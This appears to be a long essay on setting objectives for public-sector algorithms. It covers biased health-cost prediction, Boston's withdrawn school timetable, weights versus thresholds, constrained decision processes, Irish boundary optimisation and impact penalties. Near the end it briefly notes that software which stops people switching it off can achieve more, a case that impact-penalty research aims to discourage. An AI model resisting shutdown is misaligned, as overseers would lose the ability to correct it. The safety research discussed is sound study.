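American health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program of this kind. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seems a reasonable measure of need, since sick people cost more to treat and every insurer has records of cost.

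But Black patients with the same illnesses cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients, largely because they had less access to care. The program therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, and correcting the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

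The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped either. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same records. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

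A count of chronic conditions misses illness in people who never see a doctor. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme, and changing the target didn't test that assumption. Still, changing one column of data produced a large improvement, and an agency can usually try several targets with little effort before it launches a system.

### Boston's school timetable

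Start times in Boston's public schools dated mostly from 1990. About three-quarters of high school pupils started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor sleep, worse grades and depression in teenagers. Poorer teenagers tended to start earlier, and primary schools in richer neighbourhoods started later. The 1990 policy said schools should swap start times every five years, but nobody enforced it.

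Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, describe the software they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the district. Start times are hard to change because one bus serves several schools each morning, so moving one school can mean paying for more buses. Their first program, which only planned bus routes, let the district remove 50 buses in 2017 and save nearly $5 million without lengthening the average ride.

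The second program chose start times. A public consultation had produced four main goals: more high school pupils starting after 8:00, fewer primary pupils finishing after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower transport costs so that more money could go to classrooms. The district wanted to achieve these goals equitably. The program minimised a weighted average of such goals, and officials compared many versions with different weights. The version they chose would have cut the share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6% and the share of primary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have freed up to $18 million.

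The school committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017. Families then learned that 105 of the 125 schools would have new times and that some younger children would start at 7:15 (WBUR, 2017). Some would finish at 1:15 (Boston magazine, *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*). Parents told the district that they would have to pay for more after-school care (GBH, *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017), and the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said that the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour (Metro, *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*). On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable, writing that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

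The software could have taken disruption into account. Bertsimas and colleagues say in their technical appendix that limiting the change from current start times was among the goals they had explored with the district, but it was not one of the four main goals. An opinion piece by Kade Crockford and Joi Ito, cited by Masuga in *Toward a Critical Analysis Framework of Digital Algorithms for Policy Makers*, was headlined "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", which seems right. The consultation had asked about broad goals, and a parent can agree that teenagers need sleep without agreeing that a six-year-old should start school at 7:15.

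The district surveyed parents about their preferred times, but following their preferences would not have solved the problem. Parents disagreed even within a single school, and small gains in overall satisfaction would have needed dozens of extra buses. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils also had lower response rates, so a timetable built on the survey would have favoured families who already had better times.

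QUEST, a parents' group, collected accounts of people who told officials that the district had breached their trust, and blamed a process that relied too much on an algorithm. But withdrawing the new start times also harmed teenagers, who kept their early starts. Chang said that the existing times still contained "institutional inequities", according to WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*. The harm from lost sleep is slow and scattered, and no pupil can trace a poor grade to the timetable, whereas a parent who has to collect a child at 1:15 knows whom to blame. Protest is therefore a good way for officials to learn about problems like early pickups, but a poor way to learn about lost sleep.

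### Whom each method leaves out

The quickest way to draw up a list of values is to ask experts. They know about harms that the people affected may not notice, such as the effects of early school starts on teenagers, but are less likely to know how long a claimant waits on the phone. Bergup and colleagues complain that many studies of this kind consult only a few experts, often academics, and assume the rest.

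Interviewing stakeholders includes more of the people a system affects, but only those the analyst thinks to invite. Analysts invite tenants who have an association but usually miss people who have stopped dealing with the agency. A few interviews can also reveal a goal the agency had forgotten, but they can't show how many people share it.

Participatory design gives people a direct part in building the system. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a charity in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food and has volunteers deliver it. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that receive the food each helped build a model of their own views, by comparing pairs of possible deliveries or by writing rules. Whenever a donation arrived, the models ranked the possible recipients and a voting rule combined the rankings. The new system sent more food to poorer areas without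 making volunteers drive much further, and the participants thought it fairer.

The method is attractive, and it exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding. But it takes hours of each participant's time, so people with two jobs or poor health are likely to drop out. The people who eat the food did not have their own share of the vote as a group. Someone also has to decide how much each group's votes count, which is much the same question the participants came to answer.

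Researchers can also infer values from past decisions instead of asking people. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, the economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight did this for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave money to poor families who sent their children to school and to health checks. They estimated how much each household would benefit, then worked out which values would make the programme's actual priorities the best choice. PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited more. After accounting for this, the economists found that the programme had implicitly valued a given gain to an indigenous household less than the same gain to another household.

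Officials might never have noticed that from their own rules, so the method is useful for checking a policy against its stated aims. It is riskier as a source of objectives, because the officials may not have known who would benefit most, and the inferred value would then reflect their mistake rather than a value anyone held. The method also leaves out everyone whom past policy ignored and every outcome that nobody recorded. For example, someone who applied it to Robodebt would infer that Australians cared little about wrongful debts.

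All these methods tend to miss people whom the system will affect later. Slow harms fall largely on these people, such as a child now at primary school who will claim benefits in 2036. An agency could appoint someone to argue for them, though that person would have to guess at their interests.

The agency usually chooses the method and the measure, and may choose whatever suits it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) treats officials and developers as agents of the public who sometimes pursue their own interests, and who can hide this by claiming that disclosure would help people cheat. It proposes publishing how often a system errs in each direction and for which groups, since this would help cheats very little. If a fraud model wrongly flags many claims but rarely misses a fraudulent one, someone chose that balance, and the agency should have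 to explain why.

### Whether legitimacy belongs in an objective at all

Some people think it is a mistake to optimise legitimacy at all, even with better lists and measures. In their view, an agency is legitimate because it follows fair procedures, gives reasons and lets people challenge its decisions. Tyler's interviews suggest that people also judge authorities largely in this way. A claimant who never got a hearing still has a complaint, even if the agency's average trust score is high.

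An agency with a trust score in its objective may also learn to raise the score without increasing actual trust. In the benefits-review example, the best review intensity of 0.2 leaves trust at 72% in the long run. Suppose ministers require the agency to keep *surveyed* trust at 72%, and an advertising campaign can add 10 points to the survey without making anyone more cooperative. The agency can then raise its review intensity to 0.45. Savings rise from 3.6 million to about 7 million a year, but real trust falls to 62%, and the value of cooperation falls by 4 million. The yearly total of 31.8 million is lower than if the agency had reviewed nobody, even before counting the cost of the advertisements.

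Survey experiments suggest that appearances have some effect on whether people see a public decision as legitimate. Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) gave people short descriptions of public decisions, randomly varied the details, and asked how legitimate each decision was. Adding a human to oversee an algorithm made its decisions seem more legitimate, even when the description said that significant errors were likely. An agency could get the same benefit from an official who approves every decision without reviewing it.

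However, in a second experiment, on decisions by companies, Martin and Waldman (2023) found that notices and impact statements generally did not make decisions seem more legitimate. An appeal process helped when the outcome was bad, but most of that benefit disappeared if the decision had relied on something arbitrary or morally dubious, such as race or the day of the week. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, and found that explaining a decision increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, though the effects differed between the scenarios.

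The participants in these experiments were all reacting to imaginary cases. They had no reason to doubt that an appeal would work, whereas real claimants find out whether it does. A process that only looks fair may therefore be rated well in an experiment and poorly over ten years of real use, but experiments of this type cannot test that.

The best-known critique of such systems is *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which covers systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person, such as whether to grant bail. Wang and colleagues argue only that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promised, because the public accepted it on that basis. This argument does not rely on any particular theory of legitimacy.

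"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of what will happen to them, and finds at least partial evidence for each in all eight of the systems it examines. A correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, extra tutoring won't help a pupil who is likely to leave school because the family is moving. Developers may predict the wrong thing, such as health costs instead of health needs, or train the system on people unlike those it will judge. Social outcomes are hard to predict, errors fall unequally on different groups, and people change their behaviour to suit the system. Finally, letting people contest decisions properly requires explanations, access to data and staff to hear appeals, which uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. None of the eight systems seemed to provide enough of these.

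Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their operators can show otherwise, and offer 27 questions for operators to answer. They think the burden of proof should be heaviest where a public body imposes something severe on people who can't go elsewhere. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they no longer call the systems presumptively illegitimate and instead write that the systems "fail on \[their\] own terms".

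Shifting the burden of proof seems reasonable for benefits, where claimants have no other agency to turn to. But the eight systems were not a random sample, and the evidence for many of the objections is partial or circumstantial. The argument also does not cover Robodebt, which used no machine learning, or Britain's review model, which predicts whether a claim is wrong now, something staff can check, rather than what the claimant will do later. Human judgement and simple rules have serious faults too, and the paper accepts that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

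Its account of the Dutch scandal also puts too much weight on the right to contest, which does little good if the people hearing the case accept the same bad rule. Wang and colleagues present the scandal as a failure to let people challenge an automated decision. But parents did challenge the decisions, and the highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" rule until 2019.

People who want legitimacy in the objective can reply, with good reason, that leaving it out does not protect it. By Theorem 1, a system that optimises hard enough runs down whatever its objective omits, and hearings and careful explanations cost money, so cutting them helps meet a savings target. Both sides can be right. An agency can treat hearings, reasons and appeals as duties that no amount of savings can override, and still run a trust survey to detect problems, but it should not reward anyone for the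 survey result. A fall in trust would then be a reason to look for the cause, and the agency would gain nothing by using advertising to raise the result.

Such duties are easy to perform in name only. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a standard that could help, though it is meant for people who advise decision-makers. Advisers must convince the people they advise and also seek out as many different counterarguments as possible. Good publicity could be enough to meet the first condition. For a benefits agency, meeting the second might mean paying an outside body to reopen a random sample of failed appeals each year and publish how many should have succeeded.

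## Combining objectives with weights, thresholds and priority orders

Even an agency that treats hearings and appeals as fixed duties has to decide how many reviews to run. A list of goals doesn't settle that, because one plan may save more money while another keeps more of the public's trust. Choosing between them requires a rule, and a poor rule can lead to a bad choice even when the goals are sound.

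### The Pareto front

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no available plan dominates. An agency has no reason to choose a dominated plan, provided its list of goals is complete. (Limiting effects that nobody has listed takes other methods.)

Finding the front rules out wasteful plans but rarely leaves just one. In the benefits-review example, it rules out none, because every step from no reviews to full reviews brings in more money but lowers long-run trust.

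### Four rules for choosing

Suppose an agency has three plans that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals. All three are on the Pareto front. In the table, a is a plan's score on the first goal and b is its score on the second.

| Rule | What the agency picks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The highest w₁a + w₂b | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Threshold | The highest a among plans where b is at least k | (4, 4), if k is above 0 and at most 4 |
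| Strict priority | The highest a, using b only to break ties | (10, 0) |
| Smallest worst shortfall | The lowest value of whichever is larger, 10 − a or 10 − b | (4, 4) |

No choice of weights makes the balanced plan score highest. If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always scores 4, while one of the extreme plans scores at least 5 because at least one weight must be 0.5 or more. This is true even of equal weights, which an official might well choose in the hope of getting balance.

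On a graph, a straight line between the two extreme plans passes through (5, 5). The balanced plan lies below that line, in a dent in the front, so no choice of weights will select it. A plan scoring (6, 6) would lie above the line, and equal weights would select it. In *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example in which gradually raising the weight on a requirement makes the result jump from ignoring the requirement to exceeding it, without ever just meeting it. They also point out that checking for a dent means working out the front nearby, which is most of the original problem. Dents seem likely wherever a service needs a minimum size to be useful. For example, two half-staffed advice centres may help fewer people than one properly staffed centre.

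Someone who favors weights could reply that tossing a coin between the extremes gives (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4). That reply is good if the scores add up over many decisions, but less persuasive if each claimant gets only one of the two extremes.

Under a strict priority order, the second goal matters only when plans tie on the first. Exact ties are rare, so in practice the agency ignores the second goal.

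The shortfall rule protects whichever goal is furthest from its best possible score. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes two gentler formulas for balancing the interests of different people. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores and gives the lowest one the most weight. With two scores, it selects (4, 4) when the lower score has more than 60% of the weight. The Nash welfare function multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so either extreme plan scores zero.

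### The rules applied to benefit reviews

In the benefits-review example, long-run trust is 80 − 40x. An agency that uses a weight w, in millions a year for each point of trust, therefore maximises

20x − 10x² + w(80 − 40x)

which leads it to x = 1 − 2w for any weight up to 0.5. A point of trust is really worth 0.4 million, so that is the right weight. The total value in the table always uses it, whichever rule the agency followed.

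| Rule | Review intensity | Savings | Long-run trust | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 0 | 80 | 32.0 |
| Weight of 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 72 | 32.4 |
| Weight of 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 56 | 30.8 |
| Trust of at least 70 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 70 | 32.4 |
| Smallest worst shortfall | 0.38 | 6.2 | 65 | 32.1 |
| Savings first | 1 | 10.0 | 40 | 26.0 |

An agency that gives trust half its proper weight, or any weight below 0.3, does worse than one that reviews nobody. Overvaluing trust leads to smaller losses, because at worst the agency stops reviewing, which costs it 0.4 million a year, whereas undervaluing trust can cost 6.4 million. An official who is unsure of the weight should therefore lean towards a high one, at least with these numbers.

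The threshold does almost as well as the right weight, and nobody has to put an explicit price on trust. It also leaves room for error, since any minimum from 64 to 80 does at least as well as having no reviews. But the threshold still implies a price, because at a minimum of 70, giving up one more point of trust would raise savings by about 0.375 million a year. Mathematicians call this figure the threshold's multiplier, and an agency that used 0.375 as its weight would make the same choice.

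Officials who refuse to assign a value to trust can still use the multiplier to judge whether the limit is worth the loss it causes in the main objective. They needn't accept the multiplier as their own valuation of trust. Someone who thinks claimants have a right to a hearing, for example, would defend that right even if the multiplier were ten times as large.

The date when a threshold applies matters as much as its level. Requiring trust to still be above 75 after one year has no effect, because even full reviews only lower it to 76 by then. An agency could meet that requirement and still see trust eventually fall to 40.

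A little slack makes strict priority much less harmful. If the agency puts savings first but accepts any level within 5% of the maximum, it can cut its review intensity to 0.78. Savings fall by half a million a year, and trust settles at 49 instead of 40. The total is still poor, at about 29.1 million.

The shortfall rule did well in the table partly because it measured each shortfall as a share of the range that goal can cover (0 to 10 million for savings, 40 to 80 for trust). If the agency measured lost trust as a share of 80 instead, the same rule would give x = 0.5 and a total of 31.5 million. The choice of scale therefore acts as a weight, and it is easier to overlook than an explicit one. Nash welfare, which multiplies savings by trust, does worse, with x = 0.67 and a total of 30.2 million, because it gives zero savings the lowest possible score.

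Weights have an advantage over a fixed minimum when the facts change. If reviews recovered twice as much money, an agency with the right weight would move to x = 0.6 and reach 39.2 million, while one that kept the minimum of 70 would stay at x = 0.25 and reach only 36.8 million until someone revised the minimum.

All of these figures also assume that the agency knows how much its claimants actually trust it, not just a survey score that it can raise by advertising.

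### Who sets the weights

The people who build a system often set its weights by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a reservoir that supplies irrigation and hydroelectric power. An engineer gives the software a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power and a smaller penalty whenever farmers go short of water. The engineer then observes the software's behavior and adjusts the numbers until that behavior seems acceptable.

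Hayes and colleagues object that setting the weights in advance leaves most of the possible trade-offs unexamined and lets engineers make decisions that belong to a government. Engineers also have to guess at the effect of each weight, since doubling the reward for power doesn't double the power produced. Hayes and colleagues propose computing a range of good plans first, then letting the responsible officials choose among the results. A minister can judge how much more flooding to accept for a given increase in power far better than a ratio between two penalties.

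That approach becomes harder as the number of objectives grows. Vamplew and colleagues note that most available methods are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four. The invented benefits agency had seven aims.

Ramirez and colleagues also complain that weights make agencies harder to hold accountable. If the benefits agency lowers its minimum for trust from 70 to 65, anyone can see that it has relaxed the requirement. Lowering a weight from 0.375 to 0.31 has the same effect but can pass for a technical adjustment.

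### Constrained decision processes

A threshold is easy to apply to three plans on a sheet of paper. It is harder when software makes thousands of decisions in sequence, each of which affects what comes next. Researchers model that situation as a constrained decision process. The software observes a state, takes an action and receives several scores, r₀, r₁ and so on. The task is to find a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves

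maximise V(r₀), subject to V(r₁) ≥ θ₁, V(r₂) ≥ θ₂, …

V stands for the expected total of a score over time, usually with later amounts discounted, and each θ is a threshold.

The usual method starts with no price on the thresholds and adjusts the prices as the software learns. After each round, a breached threshold gets a higher price and a comfortably met one gets a lower price, though never below zero. For the benefits agency the rule could be

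new price = old price + 0.005 × (70 − trust)

and the search would go like this:

| Round | Price of trust | Review intensity | Long-run trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 59 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 64 |
| Eventually | 0.375 | 0.25 | 70 |

The price settles at the multiplier, so nobody has to guess it. The step size still has to be chosen. It is 0.005 here, and many values work, but anything above 0.025 makes the price swing back and forth without settling.

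Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed weights on a small classification task, where the model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across a very wide range, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the adjustable weight, it hit the target 15 times. It reached 84% accuracy at the target, while the fixed weight that came closest to the target gave 74%. They accept that a finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt means training the model again.

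When harm is slow, this method needs a decent forecast of where trust is heading. The rounds in the table are runs of a simulation in which the agency can see long-run trust immediately. If the agency instead adjusted the price once a year using that year's trust, the requirement would look satisfied for the first two years of full reviews and the price would stay at zero. Trust would fall below 70 in year three, reach 59 in year nine and not get back above 70 until year 20. By then the agency would have stopped reviewing altogether.

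Discounting also weakens the threshold. Suppose the agency has to keep the *discounted average* of trust, using a discount rate of 7%, at 70 or more. High trust in the early years then makes up for low trust later. Holding x at about 0.4 forever would satisfy the requirement, even though trust would eventually fall to 64.

An average can also hide large differences between places. Suppose each local office can run either full reviews or none. The most profitable way to keep average trust at 70 is to run full reviews in a quarter of the offices, where trust ends up at 40, and none in the rest, where it stays at 80. The requirement doesn't specify which claimants should face full reviews, so the agency could choose the offices at random.

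Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains that this is a general feature of constrained decision processes. The best policy may have to choose some actions at random, and the best non-random policy can be far worse. Szepesvári thinks random choice is hard to defend in many applications because it raises questions about accountability and explanation. But even checking whether any non-random policy meets the thresholds is NP-hard, which roughly means that it can become impractical for large problems.

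Szepesvári also warns against finding the right price once and then using it as a fixed weight. In the local offices example, the right price is 0.25 million a point, and at that price full reviews and no reviews score the same. Software using it as a weight could therefore run full reviews everywhere without lowering its score, and only a threshold that stays in force rules that out.

### Irish electoral boundaries

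Ireland must redraw its parliamentary constituencies at least every twelve years, and its rules for doing so combine thresholds with goals. Each constituency must have three, four or five seats and be in one piece. The number of people per representative should be the same across the country "so far as it is practicable", and the Electoral Commission should avoid breaching county boundaries "as far as practicable". The law sets no priority between these two goals when they conflict.

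Campion, Fenlon and colleagues (2026), in *Constituency Optimisation Through Hamiltonian Representation Of Mandates (COTHROM)*, turned these rules into scores. One score measures unequal representation, and another counts the borders between constituencies, which penalises sprawling shapes. A third counts detached pieces, and a fourth counts districts outside a constituency's main county. Their program minimises a weighted sum of the scores, starting from a random map and reassigning one small district at a time. To avoid getting stuck on a mediocre map, it often accepts changes that worsen the sum at first, but hardly ever does so later.

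They tested the method on County Cork, which has 20 seats in five constituencies. They kept the weight on equal representation at 1 and varied the weight on compact shapes from 0 to 2.5. For a range of weights, the program found maps with more equal representation and more compact constituencies than the legal boundaries of 2023.

This doesn't show that the commission drew a bad map, because Campion and colleagues left out mountains, rivers, continuity with earlier boundaries and responses to the public consultation. They acknowledge that such considerations partly explain the gap. But the result does give people reason to ask the commission what Cork got in return for less equal representation.

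Campion and colleagues' program treats the rule that constituencies must be in one piece as another weighted goal, because rejecting every map with a split constituency during the search stopped it from working properly. They gave the rule half the total weight and discarded any maps that still broke it at the end. That seems a sensible compromise, because without the final check the program would have treated a legal requirement as a preference.

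Because their search uses weights, it may miss good maps that lie in a dent in the front. They cite an American study of electoral districts by Swamy, King and Jacobson (2023) that avoided this problem by tracing the front with thresholds instead.

In a test on four midland counties, the program produced almost equal representation when county boundaries had no weight. With a weight of 2.5, it followed the boundaries closely, but representation became much less equal. The law states both goals in equal terms, and Campion and colleagues know of no Irish discussion of whether it permits unequal weights. They also foresee that a community that planners keep attaching to a neighbouring county may come to feel that it belongs there, and that a later consultation would record that feeling as a reason to leave the boundary alone.

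### Whether a single reward is enough

AI researchers have argued about whether software should pursue a single number. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and two colleagues at DeepMind (2021) proposed that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, software rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn about tides, invent tools and found a company. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case and say that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

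Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations can't reach the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict priority order in general. They also thought Silver and colleagues were wrong to treat multiple rewards as a special case of a single reward, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one item. They agreed that a single reward could account for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but thought it a dangerous basis for a powerful system. They compared the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything else in the world to do it.

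Some of the disagreement comes from addressing different questions. Silver and colleagues asked what could produce intelligence, and they say explicitly that this is separate from whether rewards can express every goal. They are also right that a suitably chosen reward can produce any given behaviour. For example, a reward equal to the lower of the two scores is a single number and selects (4, 4), even though the dent prevents any weighted sum from doing so.

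However, adding up this kind of reward over a series of decisions can be misleading. Suppose an agency scores (10, 0) one year and (0, 10) the next. The lower score is zero in both years, so its total reward is zero, although it has 10 on each goal over the two years. An agency that scored (4, 4) twice would get a total reward of 8, although it would have only 8 on each goal. Software that adds up yearly rewards would rank the second agency higher, but people who care about the final totals would prefer the first. Vamplew and colleagues' later paper makes the general point that such formulas have to be applied to accumulated totals, not to each step.

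*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions under which a single reward can express a goal. A person's preferences must rank any two options, with ties allowed, and must not be circular. They must also satisfy two conditions about chance, called independence and continuity, and one about delay. A single reward that depends only on the latest event can express the preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions.

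Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same third option should not reverse a preference between them. Thresholds on averages can violate this. For example, an agency might want the highest savings that keep average trust at 70 or above. It would prefer x = 0.25 (savings of 4.4 million, trust of 70) to x = 0.5 (7.5 million, 60), because the second falls below the threshold. If it instead used either plan in only half its offices and did no reviews in the rest, the x = 0.25 mixture would save 2.2 million with average trust of 75, and the x = 0.5 mixture would save 3.75 million with average trust of 70. Both mixtures meet the threshold, so the agency would now prefer the one with x = 0.5.

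Whether this counts against thresholds or against the single reward is partly a matter of taste. An agency could avoid the reversal by ranking plans first by their chance of a breach and only then by savings. But that violates continuity, because no amount of savings would then justify even a slightly higher chance of a breach. Many people think about rights this way, at least until the savings they would have to give up become very large.

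*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a more basic doubt. A single reward cannot represent the view that two values share no common measure, or that two options can be unequal without either being better. A claimant's dignity and a million pounds might be an example. An agency still has to choose, and its choice will look like a ranking to observers, but the officials who made it may not have had a ranking in mind.

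For public services, Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger practical case. They argue that software that scores each objective separately can show which trade-off it made and what a different one would have produced. If a benefits system reports only that one plan scored 0.3 less than another, neither a minister nor a court can tell whether the difference was in money or trust. Keeping the scores separate also makes it possible to correct the trade-off without rebuilding the system.

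### What thresholds cost

Ramirez and colleagues recommend thresholds for requirements that nobody should trade away and weights for preferences. That is good advice, but many objectives in public services fall between the two, and for those a threshold can be arbitrary. A benefits agency, for example, would struggle to explain why a trust score of 70 is acceptable and 69 is not. Campion and colleagues looked for a cut-off that would reproduce the Irish commission's own lists of breached county boundaries. They found one that fitted four rounds of changes, but a range of others fitted equally well, and they call any such cut-off ad hoc.

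Thresholds that each sound modest can also be impossible to meet together. Ministers might require the invented agency to save at least 5 million a year and keep long-run trust at 70 or more. But saving 5 million takes a review intensity of at least 0.29, which lowers trust to about 68. In software, the penalty weight on at least one of the thresholds would keep rising without limit, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning sign. In an agency, people may discover the conflict only after years of missing one target or the other. They might also start adjusting the figures, as some English ambulance trusts did.

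A system may meet a threshold in testing but fail it later, because the people it is used on differ from those in its data. Weights don't solve this problem either, but a threshold can give officials too much confidence.

The last problem is that a minimum easily becomes a target. If a limit constrains the agency at all, the best plan under the rule usually meets it exactly. The invented agency starts with trust at 80, so a minimum of 70 in effect allows it to lose ten points. If it plans for exactly 70 and its measure overstates trust, actual trust will be below the minimum. Bevan and Hood looked for the same effect among English hospital managers.

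Giving trust a weight even when it is above the minimum prevents most of that slide. With a weight of 0.4 and a minimum of 70, trust settles at 72, so the minimum has no effect. If officials mistakenly set the weight at 0.2, the minimum stops the agency at x = 0.25 and keeps the total at 32.4 million instead of 30.8 million. A requirement for hearings and reasons has to hold in every case, not on average.

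## Limiting side effects that nobody has listed

Weights and thresholds can protect only what someone has listed. A benefits agency could keep trust above a sensible minimum and still discover after ten years that landlords had stopped renting to anyone under review. AI researchers have looked for ways to limit such harms without listing them in advance, mostly by restricting how far or how fast a system changes the world.

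### Holding things still and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for the overoptimisation in their model. One is to have the system improve the attributes in the objective while holding all the others at their current levels. They state in Proposition 2 that any gain in the proxy then raises total value by the same amount, provided the proxy gives the measured attributes the same value that people do. The four-attribute agency, which started with 2 for savings, 2 for speed, 6 for care and 6 for trust, would raise savings and speed to 3.74 each and stop. Its total would be 19.48, not far below the best possible 20.

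The proposition is true almost by definition, but the instruction is hard to follow. An agency can't deliberately hold constant something it has never thought about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that holding omitted attributes constant remains difficult when they are many and unknown.

The other remedy is to revise the objective as the service changes. It relies on sensitivity, the paper's term for the extra value people get from one more unit of resource spent on an attribute. At the agency's starting point, raising speed by a point takes about a third as much resource as raising trust by a point, so savings and speed are the most sensitive attributes and the managers' target is the right one for now. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy covers the most sensitive attributes, any small enough improvement in it raises total value. Proposition 4 extends this to repeated revisions. Total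 value keeps rising if each new objective covers the attributes that are most sensitive by then and the service doesn't change too much between revisions. In the example, the managers' target works until all four scores reach 5, and the agency should stop optimizing for it at that point.

Theorem 3 assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as is necessary to raise a measured one. An agency that moved from 2, 2, 6, 6 to 3, 3, 6, 0 would not be efficient, because it had enough resources to make the same gains without reducing trust. Proposition 3 shows that, without this assumption, only switching the system off immediately can guarantee against a loss.

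A more demanding assumption is that somebody can tell which attributes currently matter most, including those that nobody measures. An official only has to rank them, for example by judging that the next pound is now better spent on trust than on speed, but even that requires knowing that trust is at stake.

This remedy is poorly suited to slow harm. A service that changes slowly leaves time to react, but Proposition 4 assumes people can see the results of what the system has done so far. In the benefits-review example, only a tenth of the harm that a year's full reviews eventually cause appears in that year, so officials who revised the objective every January would miss most of it.

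### Penalties for changing too much

An impact penalty doesn't require a list of things to hold still. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the software's total reward for each step as

total = r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and β is the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot crossing a room will walk around a vase instead of through it, because the detour costs little. A robot making an omelette will still break the eggs, because it can't do the job otherwise. A strict ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette too.

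The simplest choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. That measure reaches its maximum as soon as the robot breaks one vase, so the next ninety-nine cost nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability:

d = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) is how easily the system can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agency could switch to any of ten ways of running its service if it did nothing, but closing its local offices would permanently rule out three of them. Then d is 0.3. If β is 20, the closure carries a penalty of 6, so it is worthwhile only if it gains more than 6. Shorter opening hours rule nothing out, so they carry no penalty.

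Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals:

d = the average, over a set of goals g, of |V(s′, g) − V(s, g)|

V(s, g) is the most the system could achieve on goal g from state s. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, found that the goals g could be random. They argue that this works because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many, as spilled paint interferes with everything that needs a clean floor. In their small grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The full method passed all five of their tests, while software without a penalty passed two.

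"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" treats writing an objective as a repeated game, in which designers give the software a goal, watch what it does and correct the goal. A mistake such as driving to the wrong part of a factory is tolerable, but breaking expensive equipment is not, because the software will need that equipment to pursue the corrected goal. The need for correction is also why the paper's penalty formula counts gains as well as losses in what the software can achieve. Software that prevents people from switching it off can achieve more, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

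Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in a much larger simulated world, where patterns of living cells grow and change. They based the penalty on a single goal, which software generated without using any information about the task. In the most changeable version of the world, the penalised software earned 111% of the ordinary software's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. The penalty removed nearly three-quarters of the side effects in one simpler task but only about a quarter in another. When the penalty was too strong, the software stopped moving. A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, protected the cells well in worlds where little else moved, but in the changeable world it usually left the software with no reward.

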